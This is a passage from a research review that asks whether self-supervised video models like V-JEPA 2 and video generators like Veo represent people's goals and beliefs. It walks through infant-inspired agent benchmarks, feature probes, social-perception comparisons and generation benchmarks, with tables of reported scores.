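| Agent-specific preference | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| Blocked goal | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Efficient path, against the old detour | 97.5 | 98.1 | 94.9 |
| Efficient path, against a detour of equal duration | 99.7 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
| Detour by an efficient or an inefficient agent | 34.1 | 85.7 | 96.6 |
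| Key not needed, no barrier | 97.9 | 78.4 | 98.8 |
| Key not needed, barrier out of the way | 91.9 | 52.4 | 97.0 |
| Key needed in one ending only | 64.2 | 83.5 | 99.7 |

IRENE can tell agents apart but fails the basic preference test, which would be odd if it had a general grasp of goals. When Bortoletto and colleagues kept only the links between neighbouring items in its graphs, its score on agent-specific preferences rose to 98.2%, while its score against the old detour fell to 31.7%. Swings this large suggest that a single good score reflects a network's design more than its understanding of agents.

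HBToM treats each agent as having its own preferences and its own level of efficiency, and it updates both from trial to trial. It also measures surprise differently. Besides scoring how unlikely each observation is, it tracks how far its beliefs about the agent have to move. For goals, the measure is the largest value over the test trial of

½ Σ_g | P_t(g) − P_0(g) |

where P_0(g) is the probability of goal g at the start and P_t(g) the probability at time t. Suppose that after eight trials the program gives the ball a probability of 0.9 and the bear 0.1. If the agent heads for the bear and those become 0.02 and 0.98, the surprise is 0.88. If it heads for the ball and they become 0.99 and 0.01, the surprise is 0.09. The colour of the bear and the length of the path have no direct effect on the result, whereas both can affect an error in pixels.

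HBToM's near-perfect scores relied on programmers, who supplied the possible goals, the rules of the grid and the planner. They also tuned the final plausibility rating on synthetic episodes. Bortoletto and colleagues left HBToM out of their own comparison because, they say, those episodes resemble the test set.

In *AGENT*, Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021) found the same contrast in a second benchmark, made of three-dimensional animations with walls, ramps, doors and bridges. It covers preferences and efficiency, and adds two kinds of inference. In one, an agent jumps while part of its path is hidden by a screen, which then falls to show whether there was anything to jump over. In the other, an agent climbs a medium-sized wall for one object but not for another, and later chooses between them.

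A single human rater put the two endings in the right order 91% of the time. After training on every type of trial, an inverse-planning program called BIPaCK scored 96% and a version of ToMnet scored 90%. When Shu and colleagues held out one type of trial from training, BIPaCK scored 94% and ToMnet scored 65%. When they held out a whole scenario, BIPaCK scored 94% and ToMnet scored 71%.

The network also relied on a shortcut to score 90%. It scored 100% on preference trials in which the less-liked object stood behind the harder obstacle, but 57% when both objects were equally easy to reach and only the agent's preference could determine the answer. Both models received the objects' positions and sizes as clean data for these results, so poor vision cannot explain the errors.

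Shu and colleagues argue that to pass the benchmark, a model needs knowledge from outside the dataset, either built in or learned from other data. A model trained on a million hours of video is an obvious candidate to have learned it. But few researchers have used the benchmark. Bortoletto and colleagues reported in 2024 that no other paper had done so, that it came without model code, and that they could not reproduce its results.

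### V-JEPA and impossible physics

Researchers have run many expectation-violation tests about objects on large video models. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, on pairs of clips in which one breaks a physical rule. For example, a ball might roll behind a screen and never come out. The model was not trained on the tests. It predicted the features of upcoming frames, and the researchers compared these predictions with the features of the actual frames.

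V-JEPA picked out the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. Untrained copies of the network scored close to chance, and so did VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two language models that took video input and had to say which clip was impossible. Even a version of V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of video beat chance on IntPhys.

In a comparison of five trained models with 20 untrained ones, training clearly helped with objects that vanish or change shape, but made no significant difference for collisions, colour changes or solid objects passing through each other. Garrido and colleagues chose the number of past frames that gave each model its best score on each property, so the figures are best-case results.

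The advantage nearly disappears on harder material. *IntPhys 2* (2025) introduced more realistic scenes, some with a moving camera. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, report 52% for a version of V-JEPA 2 on this benchmark, compared with 96% for people. In one scene that the *IntPhys 2* researchers examined frame by frame, V-JEPA's error rose when a ball rolled into view and sped up, but was no higher when the ball failed to reappear from behind a screen. They suggest that looking back almost 200 frames was too difficult for the model. An agent test also requires memory, since all the evidence about what the agent prefers comes from earlier events.

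### When the error has another cause

Two papers from November 2026 question what these errors measure. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each setting, the ball either stopped at platform height, which is possible only if the platform is there, or kept falling, which is possible only at the gap. An error that tracked physical possibility would be higher when the ball fell through the platform or stopped at the gap.

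On average, V-JEPA 2 had a higher error when the ball stopped than when it fell, whether or not there was anything to stop it. Testing only with the gap would have suggested that the model predicts unsupported balls will fall, while testing only with the platform would have suggested that it predicts balls will fall through solid surfaces. When the researchers set a fixed threshold for calling a clip impossible, the model wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips.

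They also found that replacing real footage with a single repeated frame usually raised the error, and that shifting the colours of a whole clip lowered it. The model may still have some physical knowledge, since a linear probe on its features separated possible from impossible events in new scenes 58% of the time, modestly above chance. But the prediction error mixes any such knowledge with everything else that makes footage hard to predict.

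Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, checked whether the prediction error occurs where the impossible event is visible. They marked the patches and moments that show the event and compared the error there with the error over the whole picture. The two measures gave different answers for 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%). In 19 of these, only the whole-picture score was right, so the correct answer depended on error outside the marked patches and moments.

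That percentage comes from an early stage of Xu and Cai's training of a small V-JEPA on footage from infants' head cameras. By the end of training, the two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs, although accuracy was still near 50%. Published models can have this problem too. On one set of tests, a V-JEPA trained on other head-camera footage scored about 80%, but only 54% when just the relevant patches counted.

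Models differ in how much their prediction error responds to irrelevant changes. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) compared the error when a controlled object jumped to a new place, which no action could cause, with the error when something changed colour. In a task with two rooms, the jump produced 1.3 times as much error as the colour change in one action-conditioned model, but 7.5 times as much in a model trained to compare the results of different actions from the same starting point.

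These problems are likely to be worse in tests about agents, because a woman picking up the wrong cup looks ordinary, while an impossible physical event leaves something strange in the picture, such as a missing ball. The two endings also differ in ways that affect prediction. A detour is longer and has more turns than a straight path, and one toy may be harder to draw than another. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark controls for duration in one of its efficiency tests but not for the curve of the path, so a model whose error rises whenever something turns a corner would pass.

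### The experiment nobody has published

As of early December 2026, no published test of this kind on agents appears to have used V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2 or any other large video model that learned without human labels. The nearest studies either test small networks trained on the benchmark's own episodes or question models in words. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (2024), for example, uses cartoons like those in AGENT to question models that answer in text. *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda, Dillon and colleagues, 2024) extends the infant-inspired approach to social relationships and beliefs. Garrido and colleagues say infants may have inborn systems for understanding agents, among other things, but all three of their benchmarks are about objects.

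A good first experiment would return to Woodward's hand, ball and bear, because V-JEPA 2 has seen a great many hands and probably few triangles on grids. Half the clips would begin with the hand choosing the ball, and half with it choosing the bear. The toys would then swap places, and both halves would continue with the same two endings. Let E(bear | ball) be the error when the hand takes the bear after a history of taking the ball, and so on. The quantity of interest is

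D = [E(bear | ball) − E(ball | ball)] − [E(bear | bear) − E(ball | bear)]

D is positive if the model predicts that the hand will stay with its toy, negative if it predicts that the hand will repeat its direction, and zero if the history makes no difference.

Suppose the bear's fur adds 0.10 to the error whenever the hand picks it up, and a change of toy adds 0.03. The first bracket is then 0.13 and the second is 0.07, so D is 0.06 and the fur's effect cancels out. On the usual count of correct pairs, the model would be right after the ball history and wrong after the bear history, so it would score 50% and the effect of the change of toy would not show.

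Several details would decide whether the result meant anything:

- **Length.** Episodes in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark can last two minutes, while V-JEPA 2's longest training clips lasted about 16 seconds. One or two short reaches and the test would have to fit into that window.
- **No view of the ending.** The encoder should process only the frames before the hand commits to a side. Hristov and colleagues note that if it processes the whole clip first, the ending can influence the prediction.
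- **Location.** Following Xu and Cai, the researchers should count the error only in patches that the hand could cross on its way to either toy.
- **A physical control.** Some clips should show the hand passing through a solid barrier. If the model's error does not respond to that, its failure to respond to a change of goal would tell researchers very little.
- **Choices fixed in advance.** Gandhi and colleagues scored their networks by the largest error because it gave better results than the average, while Hein and Diepold found the average better on most tests. With no agreed measure, researchers should pick one before they see the scores.

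A positive D could simply mean that the model has learned to associate this hand with this toy. Gergely's jump is a better guide for ruling that out. The researchers could film a hand arching over a barrier to reach a toy, and the same arch with no barrier. They could then follow each film with the same two endings, in which the table is clear and the hand either arches or reaches straight. A model that only repeats movements would predict another arch in both cases. A model that represents the reach as a sensible way to get the toy should predict a straight reach after the film with the barrier, but predict it less strongly after the unnecessary arch.

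A result of zero would be harder to interpret, because a slight leaning towards the ball might not change V-JEPA 2's single best answer.

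## What can be read from the features of video models

A probe can detect that a video model's features favour one goal even when the difference is too small to change the model's prediction. Researchers have trained probes on video models to identify a person's next action, to tell intended actions from accidents, and to match people's judgements of social scenes. None of these labels is a goal, so it matters in each case whether a system could give the right answer without knowing what the person wants.

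### Predicting the next action in a kitchen

Epic-Kitchens-100 contains 100 hours of cooking footage from head-mounted cameras. In its anticipation task, a model receives a clip that stops one second before an action begins and must predict the action as a verb and a noun, such as "open fridge". Several actions are often plausible, so the model gives five guesses. The score, recall-at-5, is the percentage of cases where the five guesses include the correct action. It is calculated separately for each type of action and then averaged, so that common actions do not dominate.

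Assran and colleagues scored 39.7 with a probe on V-JEPA 2's frozen features, which they describe as a 44% relative improvement on the previous best model. That puts the earlier score at about 27.6. Mur-Labadia and colleagues name PlausiVL, a video-language model, as the earlier reference for this task, so the improvement did not depend on learning from text. Their V-JEPA 2.1 scored 40.8, a small gain for a model with twice as many weights, trained on 142 million images instead of one million.

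Part of V-JEPA 2's success may come from its training footage. Assran and colleagues searched their largest source of YouTube video for scenes that closely resembled four target datasets, including the training portion of Epic-Kitchens. They excluded the evaluation videos from the pool, but the model had still learned from a lot of similar footage before anyone trained the probe.

A model can often predict a person's next action without representing their goal. A woman who walks up to a fridge will open it whether she wants milk or butter, so the model only needs to detect the fridge and her approach. Her goal affects what she takes once the door is open, but the model can include both "take milk" and "take butter" in its five predictions. If information about her goal raised the probability of "take milk" from 0.3 to 0.8, recall-at-5 would probably stay the same, because "take milk" would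 be among the five predictions either way. Cooking also follows routines, such as drying what has just been washed, so a table of the five actions that most often follow each action would often include the correct one.

The head-mounted camera also provides information, because it tends to point at whatever the wearer is about to use. The wearer, whose actions the model predicts, is mostly out of view, so the model never has to infer what someone else is attending to by observing them from the outside.

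Mur-Labadia and colleagues also report a result on Ego4D, another collection of first-person video, where the model has to predict where the person will next interact with an object, and how soon. This is closer to asking what a hand is reaching for. V-JEPA 2.1 scored 7.71 out of 100, the best result at the time. The score is low partly because the measure requires both the place and the timing to be right, but it also indicates that singling out one object is much harder than listing five likely actions.

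A better test for goals would use pairs of clips with the same ending and different beginnings. Both would end with a woman at the open fridge, but in one she has just put tea bags into two cups, and in the other she has put bread in the toaster. The probe would get one guess at whether she will take out milk or butter. To choose correctly, it would need features that retain information about the earlier step. It should also beat a simple table of what people usually take from the fridge after handling tea bags.

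### Intended and accidental actions

Whether an action is an accident depends on what the person was trying to do. Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019), in *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, turned this into a test with 20,338 clips from YouTube compilations of people failing at things. Workers marked the moment when each action started to go wrong, and typically agreed to within about half a second. The benchmark has three tasks:

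- **Classification.** Decide whether a one-second clip shows an intended action, an accident or the transition between them.
- **Localisation.** Find the moment in a longer video when the action goes wrong.
- **Anticipation.** Predict the label of the clip 1.5 seconds ahead.

The researchers compared networks that had learned from unlabelled video in different ways. One had learned to judge playback speed, another to put shuffled clips in order, and a third to identify the features of a missing clip from the clips on either side. Of these three tasks, the last is the most similar to how V-JEPA 2 learns. For comparison, the researchers also used a network trained on Kinetics, a collection of more than 600,000 videos that people had labelled by action.

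| What the network had learned from | Classification (%; chance 33.3) | Localisation within one second (%; chance 25.9) | Anticipation (%; chance 50.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled actions | 53.6 | 69.2 | 59.7 |
| Playback speed | 53.4 | 65.3 | 56.7 |
| Missing clips | 50.0 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Shuffled clips | 49.8 | 43.3 | 51.0 |
| Nothing beforehand | 48.2 | 47.8 | 50.8 |

For classification and localisation, the researchers trained only a linear classifier on frozen features, while for anticipation they trained the whole network further. On localisation, people scored 88.0% and the network that had learned from missing clips scored 52.0%, slightly less than a fixed guess near the middle of every video (53.1%). But these networks were small and took in about a second of video at a time, so their scores are weak evidence about a model like V-JEPA 2.

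Epstein and colleagues also sorted 270 videos by the cause of the accident. Their models did worst when the cause was something in the environment, such as ice, or a sudden intervention, such as a bird swooping in. They also did relatively poorly when the person could not see something important or did not know something, for example that fire is hot. In those videos, the person is acting on a false or incomplete belief, and an observer can make sense of what goes wrong only by keeping track of what the person knows.

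*Self-supervised Learning for Unintentional Action Prediction* (Zatsarynna, Abu Farha and Gall, 2022) later improved the scores by training a network without labels to give neighbouring clips similar features and to tell which of two clips came first. With a linear classifier on frozen features, this network scored 60.9% on classification and 70.5% on localisation, above the network trained on labelled actions. On anticipation it scored 62.4%, below the other network's 67.6%. The anticipation scores come from the researchers' own rerun of the comparison, because they could not reproduce the original figures.

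Nearly all of the improvement in classification came from learning the order of clips. Training on clip order alone gave 60.0%, while training on neighbouring clips alone gave 52.3%. This suggests a shortcut, because the intended action comes first in a compilation of failures and the accident follows. A network that can tell early clips from late ones can therefore often tell intended actions from accidents. Zatsarynna and colleagues acknowledge that the videos are biased in what they show and in when things go wrong. Adding clips of people succeeding at the same stunts would help, because a late clip would then no longer imply a failure.

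Accidents also tend to look different from deliberate actions, since people flail and objects fly about. Cases where appearances mislead are more informative, such as a goalkeeper who dives on purpose or a man who calmly puts salt in his tea by mistake. A probe could not classify both correctly from disorderly movement alone. It might still have learned that goalkeepers dive and that salt does not go in tea, so the test would also need a man who wants salty tea and has shown this earlier in the clip.

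### How people judge a social scene

Researchers can also compare models with what observers perceive, rather than with what a person really intended. *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of this kind, tested 348 image models, eight video models and more than 20 language models using 250 three-second clips of everyday social actions. At least ten people rated each clip on scales that included how far apart the people in it were, whether they faced each other, whether they were acting jointly or communicating, and how pleasant and intense the scene was. Four other people watched the clips in a brain scanner.

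For each model, the researchers fitted a linear map from its features to the ratings and brain responses for 200 clips, then tested it on the other 50. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. Image models received seven frames from each clip. Language models received one-sentence captions written by people who had watched the clips.

Many of the vision models predicted the size of the scene about as well as the raters' agreement allowed. But for every social and action rating, the best model was a language model. Of the 30 models with the highest average score across all ratings, 28 were language models, two were image models and none were video models. On average, video models did better than image models at predicting communication, pleasantness and intensity, but no better at predicting whether people were acting jointly.

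The results differed for brain responses, where video models clearly beat image models in areas that respond to motion, bodies and objects, and in the rear part of the superior temporal sulcus, a region that responds to social interaction. Their advantage largely disappeared further forward in the same region. There X3D-S, the video model with the best overall brain score, reached a correlation of 0.25, compared with 0.29 for a short list of hand-designed features. Language models were not the best in any area.

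The language models had a large advantage because the people who wrote the captions had already watched and understood the clips. Garcia and colleagues had asked these people to describe the "actions and interactions", and captions for scenes with a lot of communication often contained words like "talking". Shuffling the words in the captions made no significant difference for most ratings. The comparison therefore shows that a person's summary contains social information that is hard to extract from these vision models, but it doesn't show that language models are better at perceiving people.

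The video models had also trained on Kinetics, where a network can do well by recognising the type of action. V-JEPA 2 learns differently, so it needed a separate test.

#### What twelve numbers can do

Qin and Isik (2025), in *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, used the same clips to find out what the vision models were missing. They estimated the 3D positions of 45 points on each person's body, then reduced these to each person's position and facing direction, which takes six numbers per person, or 12 per clip.

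The 12 numbers predicted the ratings almost as well as the full set of 270, with an average difference in correlation of 0.03. The full set did better than 99% of more than 350 vision networks at predicting whether people faced each other and better than 76% at predicting whether they were communicating, but only the advantage for facing was statistically significant. Leaving out depth lowered the correlations by 0.29 on average.

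Qin and Isik then added the 12 numbers to each network's features. The average correlation rose by 0.29 for facing, 0.15 for communicating and 0.08 for physical interaction. If the networks' features had already contained this information in an easily readable form, adding it would have made little difference.

Where two people stand and which way they face is enough to predict much of what observers report about their interaction. Qin and Isik averaged the body positions over all 90 frames of each clip, so the 12 numbers contain no movement. A video model that matched the ratings perfectly might represent only how the bodies are arranged, and nothing about what either person wanted. Qin and Isik expect that judging motivations and intentions requires more than these features. In social scenes, a probe for goals should therefore have to outperform a baseline that includes body positions and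 directions.

#### Training on human judgements

Garcia and Isik, in the 2026 version of *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, tested V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1. They showed 245 participants three clips at a time from the same set of 250 and asked which was the odd one out, based on what the people in the clips were doing. From the 49,484 answers, they estimated how similar participants found each pair of clips. They then checked whether the pairs that participants found similar also had similar features in each model. The score is a squared rank correlation, with a maximum of about 0.213 because the participants' answers were not fully consistent.

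| Model | Score before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 (about 300 million weights) | 0.087 | 0.172 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 (about 86 million weights) | 0.058 | 0.165 |
| X3D-M, the best video model without fine-tuning | 0.124 | not tested |
| Best language model, given captions | 0.134 | not tested |

Before fine-tuning, both V-JEPA models matched people less well than X3D-M, which was trained on labelled actions. However, the V-JEPA models tested were small versions, and the largest V-JEPA 2.1 model has two billion parameters.

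Fine-tuning adjusted fewer than 2% of each model's weights. For each human answer, it moved the two clips that people had grouped together closer in the model's features and pushed the odd one out further away. At intervals, it also took 24 clips together and compared the distances among them with the human similarities. The improvement held for 50 clips not used in training, though the test contained only 368 sets of three. V-JEPA 2.1 reached only 0.123 when trained instead on a language model's similarities between captions, so the human answers contributed something the captions did not.

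Fine-tuning also changed which parts of each frame the model relied on. V-JEPA 2.1 had tended to concentrate on one spot, such as one person's torso. After fine-tuning, it drew on both people, including their hands and where they were looking.

Garcia and Isik conclude that social perception was latent in the models and that fine-tuning on human judgements made it accessible. This is plausible, since changing so few weights had such a large effect. But unlike training a probe, fine-tuning changes what the encoder computes, so it may also have added something that was not there before. One test would be to apply the same fine-tuning to networks trained only on clips without people. If they improved as much, the gain could not come from anything the V-JEPA models had learned from videos of people.

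### Goals and relationships of moving shapes

Faces, postures and kitchens provide so many cues that it is hard to tell which ones a probe relies on. Animations of simple shapes remove most of these cues, and because a program generates the movements, researchers know each agent's goal exactly. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes PHASE, a set of 500 such animations. In each, two agents move around a room with walls, circles they may be able to push, and a coloured landmark in every corner. Each agent has one of 36 goals, such as getting the blue circle to the red landmark or keeping the other agent away from it. The agents' relationship is friendly, neutral or adversarial.

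Garcia and Isik trained a linear probe to identify the relationship from V-JEPA 2.1's features, using 400 of the PHASE animations, and tested it on the other 100. The probe was right 55% of the time with features from before the model's fine-tuning and 81% with features from after it. Chance is 33%, although always answering "friendly" would be right for about 40% of the full set. The encoder had not trained on PHASE, so the effect of fine-tuning on similarity judgements about real people carried over to shapes without faces or bodies.

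That is the most encouraging result so far for the idea that video models can represent social information. It is further from human performance than it first appears, because Garcia and Isik compare it with an earlier estimate of about 83% for people, while the 200 participants tested by Ying and colleagues reached 89%.

The relationship is also much less specific than the goal. Two agents pulling a circle in opposite directions are adversaries whichever corners they are heading for, and jerky movement alone may indicate a struggle. The participants identified the relationship in 89% of cases but the exact goal in only 78%.

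#### Inferring goals by simulation

Ying and colleagues compared people with SIMPLE, an inverse-planning program that includes physics. A hypothesis in SIMPLE specifies each agent's goal, its attitude to the other agent and its strength. The program works as follows:

1. It proposes 15 hypotheses from rough cues, such as which landmark an agent has moved closer to.
2. For each hypothesis, it simulates what the agents would do. A planner chooses their actions, and a physics engine works out the resulting movements and collisions. The simulated agents have a limited view and act on their own beliefs about where things are.
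3. It compares the simulated movements with the observed ones and tends to pick a stretch where they differ most. It proposes a new hypothesis from that stretch and decides whether to adopt it.
4. It repeats this process for six rounds, then adds up the probabilities of the hypotheses that share a goal.

The probability of the observed movements under hypothesis h is proportional to

exp(−β Σ_t ‖ s_t − ŝ_t(h) ‖)

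where s_t is the observed state at time t, ŝ_t(h) is the simulated state and β is 0.05. Suppose the simulation for "blue circle to the red landmark" differs from the observed movements by a total of 10 units, and the one for "blue circle to the yellow landmark" by 50. The first goal then makes the movements e² times as likely, or about 7.4 times.

SIMPLE's probabilities correlated with the spread of human answers at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships. Every alternative had correlations below 0.6. The alternatives included SocialGNN, a network trained on labelled PHASE animations that takes the positions of the agents and objects as input, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a video-language model from 2025 that is well behind current models.

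The difference was clearest when both agents wanted the same circle in different places. SocialGNN got the relationship wrong in all of these animations and often labeled the agents as collaborating, since two agents move along with one object in both conflict and collaboration. SIMPLE got 91% of these relationships right, because no shared goal would produce such conflicting movements in its simulations. It was less accurate on the exact goals, at 59% compared with 76% for people, though the small number of cases leaves a margin of about 18 points either way.

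A version of SIMPLE without physics often correctly classified agents as having nothing to do with each other, but it identified only 35% of their goals in those animations. Whether an agent is trying to push a circle to a landmark depends partly on whether it is strong enough, and that version had no information about forces.

SIMPLE had major advantages over the networks. It received a list of all possible goals, and exact positions instead of pixels. PHASE's animations also came from the kind of simulator that SIMPLE runs, so SIMPLE had a model of the process that generated them built in. The comparison is good evidence that the movements contain enough information to identify goals, and that people's answers resemble those of a system that simulates planning and physics. It is weaker evidence about what networks can learn, and neither SocialGNN nor Gemini 2.5 Pro is a predictive video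 model.

Researchers could test whether V-JEPA 2.1 represents agents' goals by training Garcia and Isik's probe on the 36 goals instead of the three relationships. They would need to end each animation before the agent succeeds. Otherwise, the probe could learn to find the circle that ends up on a landmark.

### From reading features to changing them

Researchers studying physics in video models have altered the information in features as well as read it. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2's encoder, some to identify how a ball was moving and others to distinguish possible events from impossible ones. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but they could read its direction only from about a third of the way through the network, where the other probes also began to detect impossible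 events.

This information was clearest in the middle layers and faded towards the output, which is another reason not to probe only the last layer for goals.

The researchers tested what the information depended on by restricting attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to pass information between patches of video. In the layers where direction became readable, they blocked connections between patches that were close together in space, time or both.

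| Nearby connections blocked | Ball's direction (R², where 1 is a perfect fit) | Possible or impossible event (% correct) | Objects in still images (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| In space | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| In time | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| In both, over a shorter range | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

Blocking connections across time reduced detection of impossible events almost to chance but only slightly reduced recognition of objects in still images. The damage was therefore fairly specific to information about how things change over time.

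Joseph and colleagues also tried to make the features indicate a different direction of movement. When they shifted the features along a single axis, the direction that probes read from them stayed more than 80 degrees from the target, but shifting them along all the axes that the probes had found brought it within half a degree. The direction of one ball was spread over some 40 to 50 axes. A person's goal may well be spread out in the same way, so if shifting the features along one axis between "reaching for the cup" and "reaching for the glass" had no effect, that would not show that the model ignores the goal.

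The features that indicated the ball's direction barely overlapped with those that indicated whether an event was possible, even though both depended on the same attention connections. The model did not seem to use a single description of the ball's motion for every purpose. It may not have a single description of a person's goal either, which would make goals harder to find. A probe for the object of a reach and a probe for whether an action went wrong could both succeed while relying on features unrelated to each other.

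The interventions also don't show whether V-JEPA 2's predictor, given the altered features, would forecast a ball rolling the other way, because Joseph and colleagues measured the effects with probes on the encoder's features.

An equivalent experiment on goals could use animations like those in PHASE. Researchers would choose moments when an agent is going around a wall and would move the same way whether its goal was the red landmark or the yellow one. They would find the axes along which probes can read the goal, shift the features from "red" to "yellow", and let the predictor fill in the next few seconds. If the model uses the goal, the predicted features should resemble those of an animation in which the agent turns towards yellow after the wall. A shift along the axes for direction of movement should not have this effect. This comparison matters because agents usually move towards their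 goals, so a probe trained to find goals may have found only the direction of movement.

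## How people behave in generated video

Unlike a probe, a generated clip shows what the model itself predicts. Given a picture of a woman walking back into a kitchen, a generator has to generate her next action based on what it treats as likely. Generation therefore tests the third claim, that a model's predictions depend on a person's goal or belief.

One clip is weak evidence, because a generator samples from many possible continuations. In the example of the hand above the table, even an ideal model would show a movement towards the book in about one clip in four after three movements towards the cup. A good test needs many clips and has to check how often each action appears when the goal or belief changes.

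It also has to allow for the captions that generators like Veo learn from and the written prompts they receive.

### Psychology experiments as prompts

For *SVBench*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned 30 classic experiments from developmental and social psychology into prompts for video generators. The main benchmark has 135 prompts, based on the 15 experiments that fit into a clip of five to ten seconds. They cover situations such as taking turns, queueing and following someone's gaze.

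Language-model agents wrote the prompts. One agent summarised what each experiment tests, and another wrote scenes for it. A critic agent then removed words for mental states, such as "realizes", and any statement of the expected outcome. It also varied the number of cues. In an example from the supplement to *SVBench* (2026), a girl is crying over a dropped ice cream. In the easy prompt, a woman kneels in front of her and opens her arms, which almost states the expected response. In the hard prompt, the woman is only sitting at the other end of the bench, so the generator has to add the comforting itself.

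A video-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged each clip on five yes-or-no criteria:

- **Experiment.** The clip shows the behaviour that the experiment is about.
- **Prompt.** It contains the people, objects and setting in the prompt.
- **Social logic.** The characters' actions make social and causal sense.
- **Cues.** Gaze, gestures and similar cues are clear.
- **Stability.** The picture does not break down.

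The score is the percentage of criteria met. OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro scored 79.6% and Veo 3.1 scored 72.4%, while the other six models scored between 27.6% and 56.4%. Scores on individual tasks varied much more:

| Task (percentage of criteria met) | Sora 2 Pro | Veo 3.1 | Other six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting someone in distress | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.0–80.0 |
| Taking turns | 94.3 | 85.7 | 37.1–62.9 |
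| Helping at a cost to oneself | 95.0 | 75.0 | 15.0–57.5 |
| Helping someone according to what they can see | 84.4 | 53.3 | 17.8–42.2 |
| Following someone's gaze | 62.2 | 68.9 | 28.9–44.4 |
| Helping someone who cannot reach a goal | 62.2 | 48.9 | 24.4–68.9 |

Someone comforting a crying child is a familiar sequence, so a generator could score 100% on the comforting task by association. Association is less likely to work on the task where the right way to help depends on what the other person can see. Sora 2 Pro led Veo 3.1 by 31 points on that task, the largest gap between them on any task. But with an average of nine prompts per task, a gap that size could come from as few as three clips.

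A clip can also earn points when nobody in it behaves as they should. In one case, a woman's gaze should have drawn a man's attention to a drawer. The characters talked to each other instead, but the clip still met one of the five criteria because it was stable. If every Veo 3.1 clip had met the criteria for prompt, cues and stability, Veo would have scored 60% before its characters' behaviour counted. It would then have needed to meet the other two criteria only 31% of the time on average to reach 72.4%. The equivalent rate for Sora 2 Pro is 49%.

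Those are lower limits, and the judge's actual figures are probably higher. But ten people who scored 160 of the clips were much stricter than Gemini on those two criteria, so the published scores probably overstate how sensibly the characters behave.

Removing cues had opposite effects on strong and weak models. Hailuo 02's score fell from 62.6% on easy prompts to 49.8% on hard ones, while Veo 3.1's rose from 66.6% to 75.8%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the stronger models can infer what people will do from very few cues, and that extra cues are hard to fit into a short clip. The second explanation might be enough on its own, since a detailed prompt gives a generator more to get wrong. Still, the leading models' scores on hard prompts are useful evidence, because those prompts contain the fewest cues about what should happen.

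### The false-belief tests

None of the 15 short tasks is a false-belief test. Peng and colleagues put the best-known false-belief test, the Sally-Anne test, among the 15 longer experiments. It has the same plot as the story of the flatmate and the cup, and that plot takes several events to set up.

According to the supplement, the researchers ran the longer experiments as 30-second videos on three specialised models. On the Sally-Anne test, LongLive scored 33.3%, Self-Forcing 40.0% and SkyReels-v2 6.7%. Each long task had only three prompts, so each score is based on 15 yes-or-no judgements, and 6.7% is a single "yes".

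The supplement describes one failure in detail. In the prompt, a woman puts a toy mouse in a blue shoe box and leaves the room. A girl moves it to a red bag, and the woman comes back to get the mouse. In LongLive's video, the woman never leaves and the mouse stays in the box, so she has no false belief to act on. Because the model failed to follow the long prompt, the video doesn't show how it would handle a false belief.

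Peng and colleagues conclude that even the strongest models systematically fail at inference about beliefs. This conclusion goes beyond their evidence, because they did not run Sora 2 Pro or Veo 3.1 on the false-belief tests.

### Stating the belief and leaving out the action

*MindWorldBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the long set-up by putting the mental state in the prompt. The generator receives a picture and a description of what a character perceives, believes or wants, with no mention of any action. The benchmark has 372 pictures and 744 prompts, and the two prompts for each picture differ only in the character's mental state.

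In the kitchen example, the picture might show the woman at the door, the kettle on the counter and the cup on the table. In the first prompt, she thinks the cup is beside the kettle, and in the second, she knows it is on the table. She should walk to the counter in the first clip and to the table in the second.

Li and colleagues describe the task as a chain from mental state to intention, from intention to action, and from action to video. The chance of a correct clip is then roughly the product of three probabilities:

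P(right intention) × P(right action, given the intention) × P(clip shows the action)

If each step worked 80% of the time, only about 51% of clips would be correct. A low score therefore doesn't show which step went wrong.

Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the clips. The main measure, intention accuracy, is the percentage of clips in which the character does what the mental state implies. Another measure, world-state maintenance, is the percentage in which the scene stays consistent with the facts. The table shows seven of the 11 models, including those with the highest and lowest intention accuracy.

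| Model | Visual quality (1–5) | Commonsense plausibility (1–5) | Intention accuracy (%) | World-state maintenance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Kling V3 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 47.2 | 66.3 |
| Wan 2.6 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 39.0 | 59.9 |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 4.3 | 4.3 | 29.3 | 52.9 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 23.0 | 68.3 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 13.0 | 32.5 |
| LTX-2.3 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 11.9 | 58.7 |

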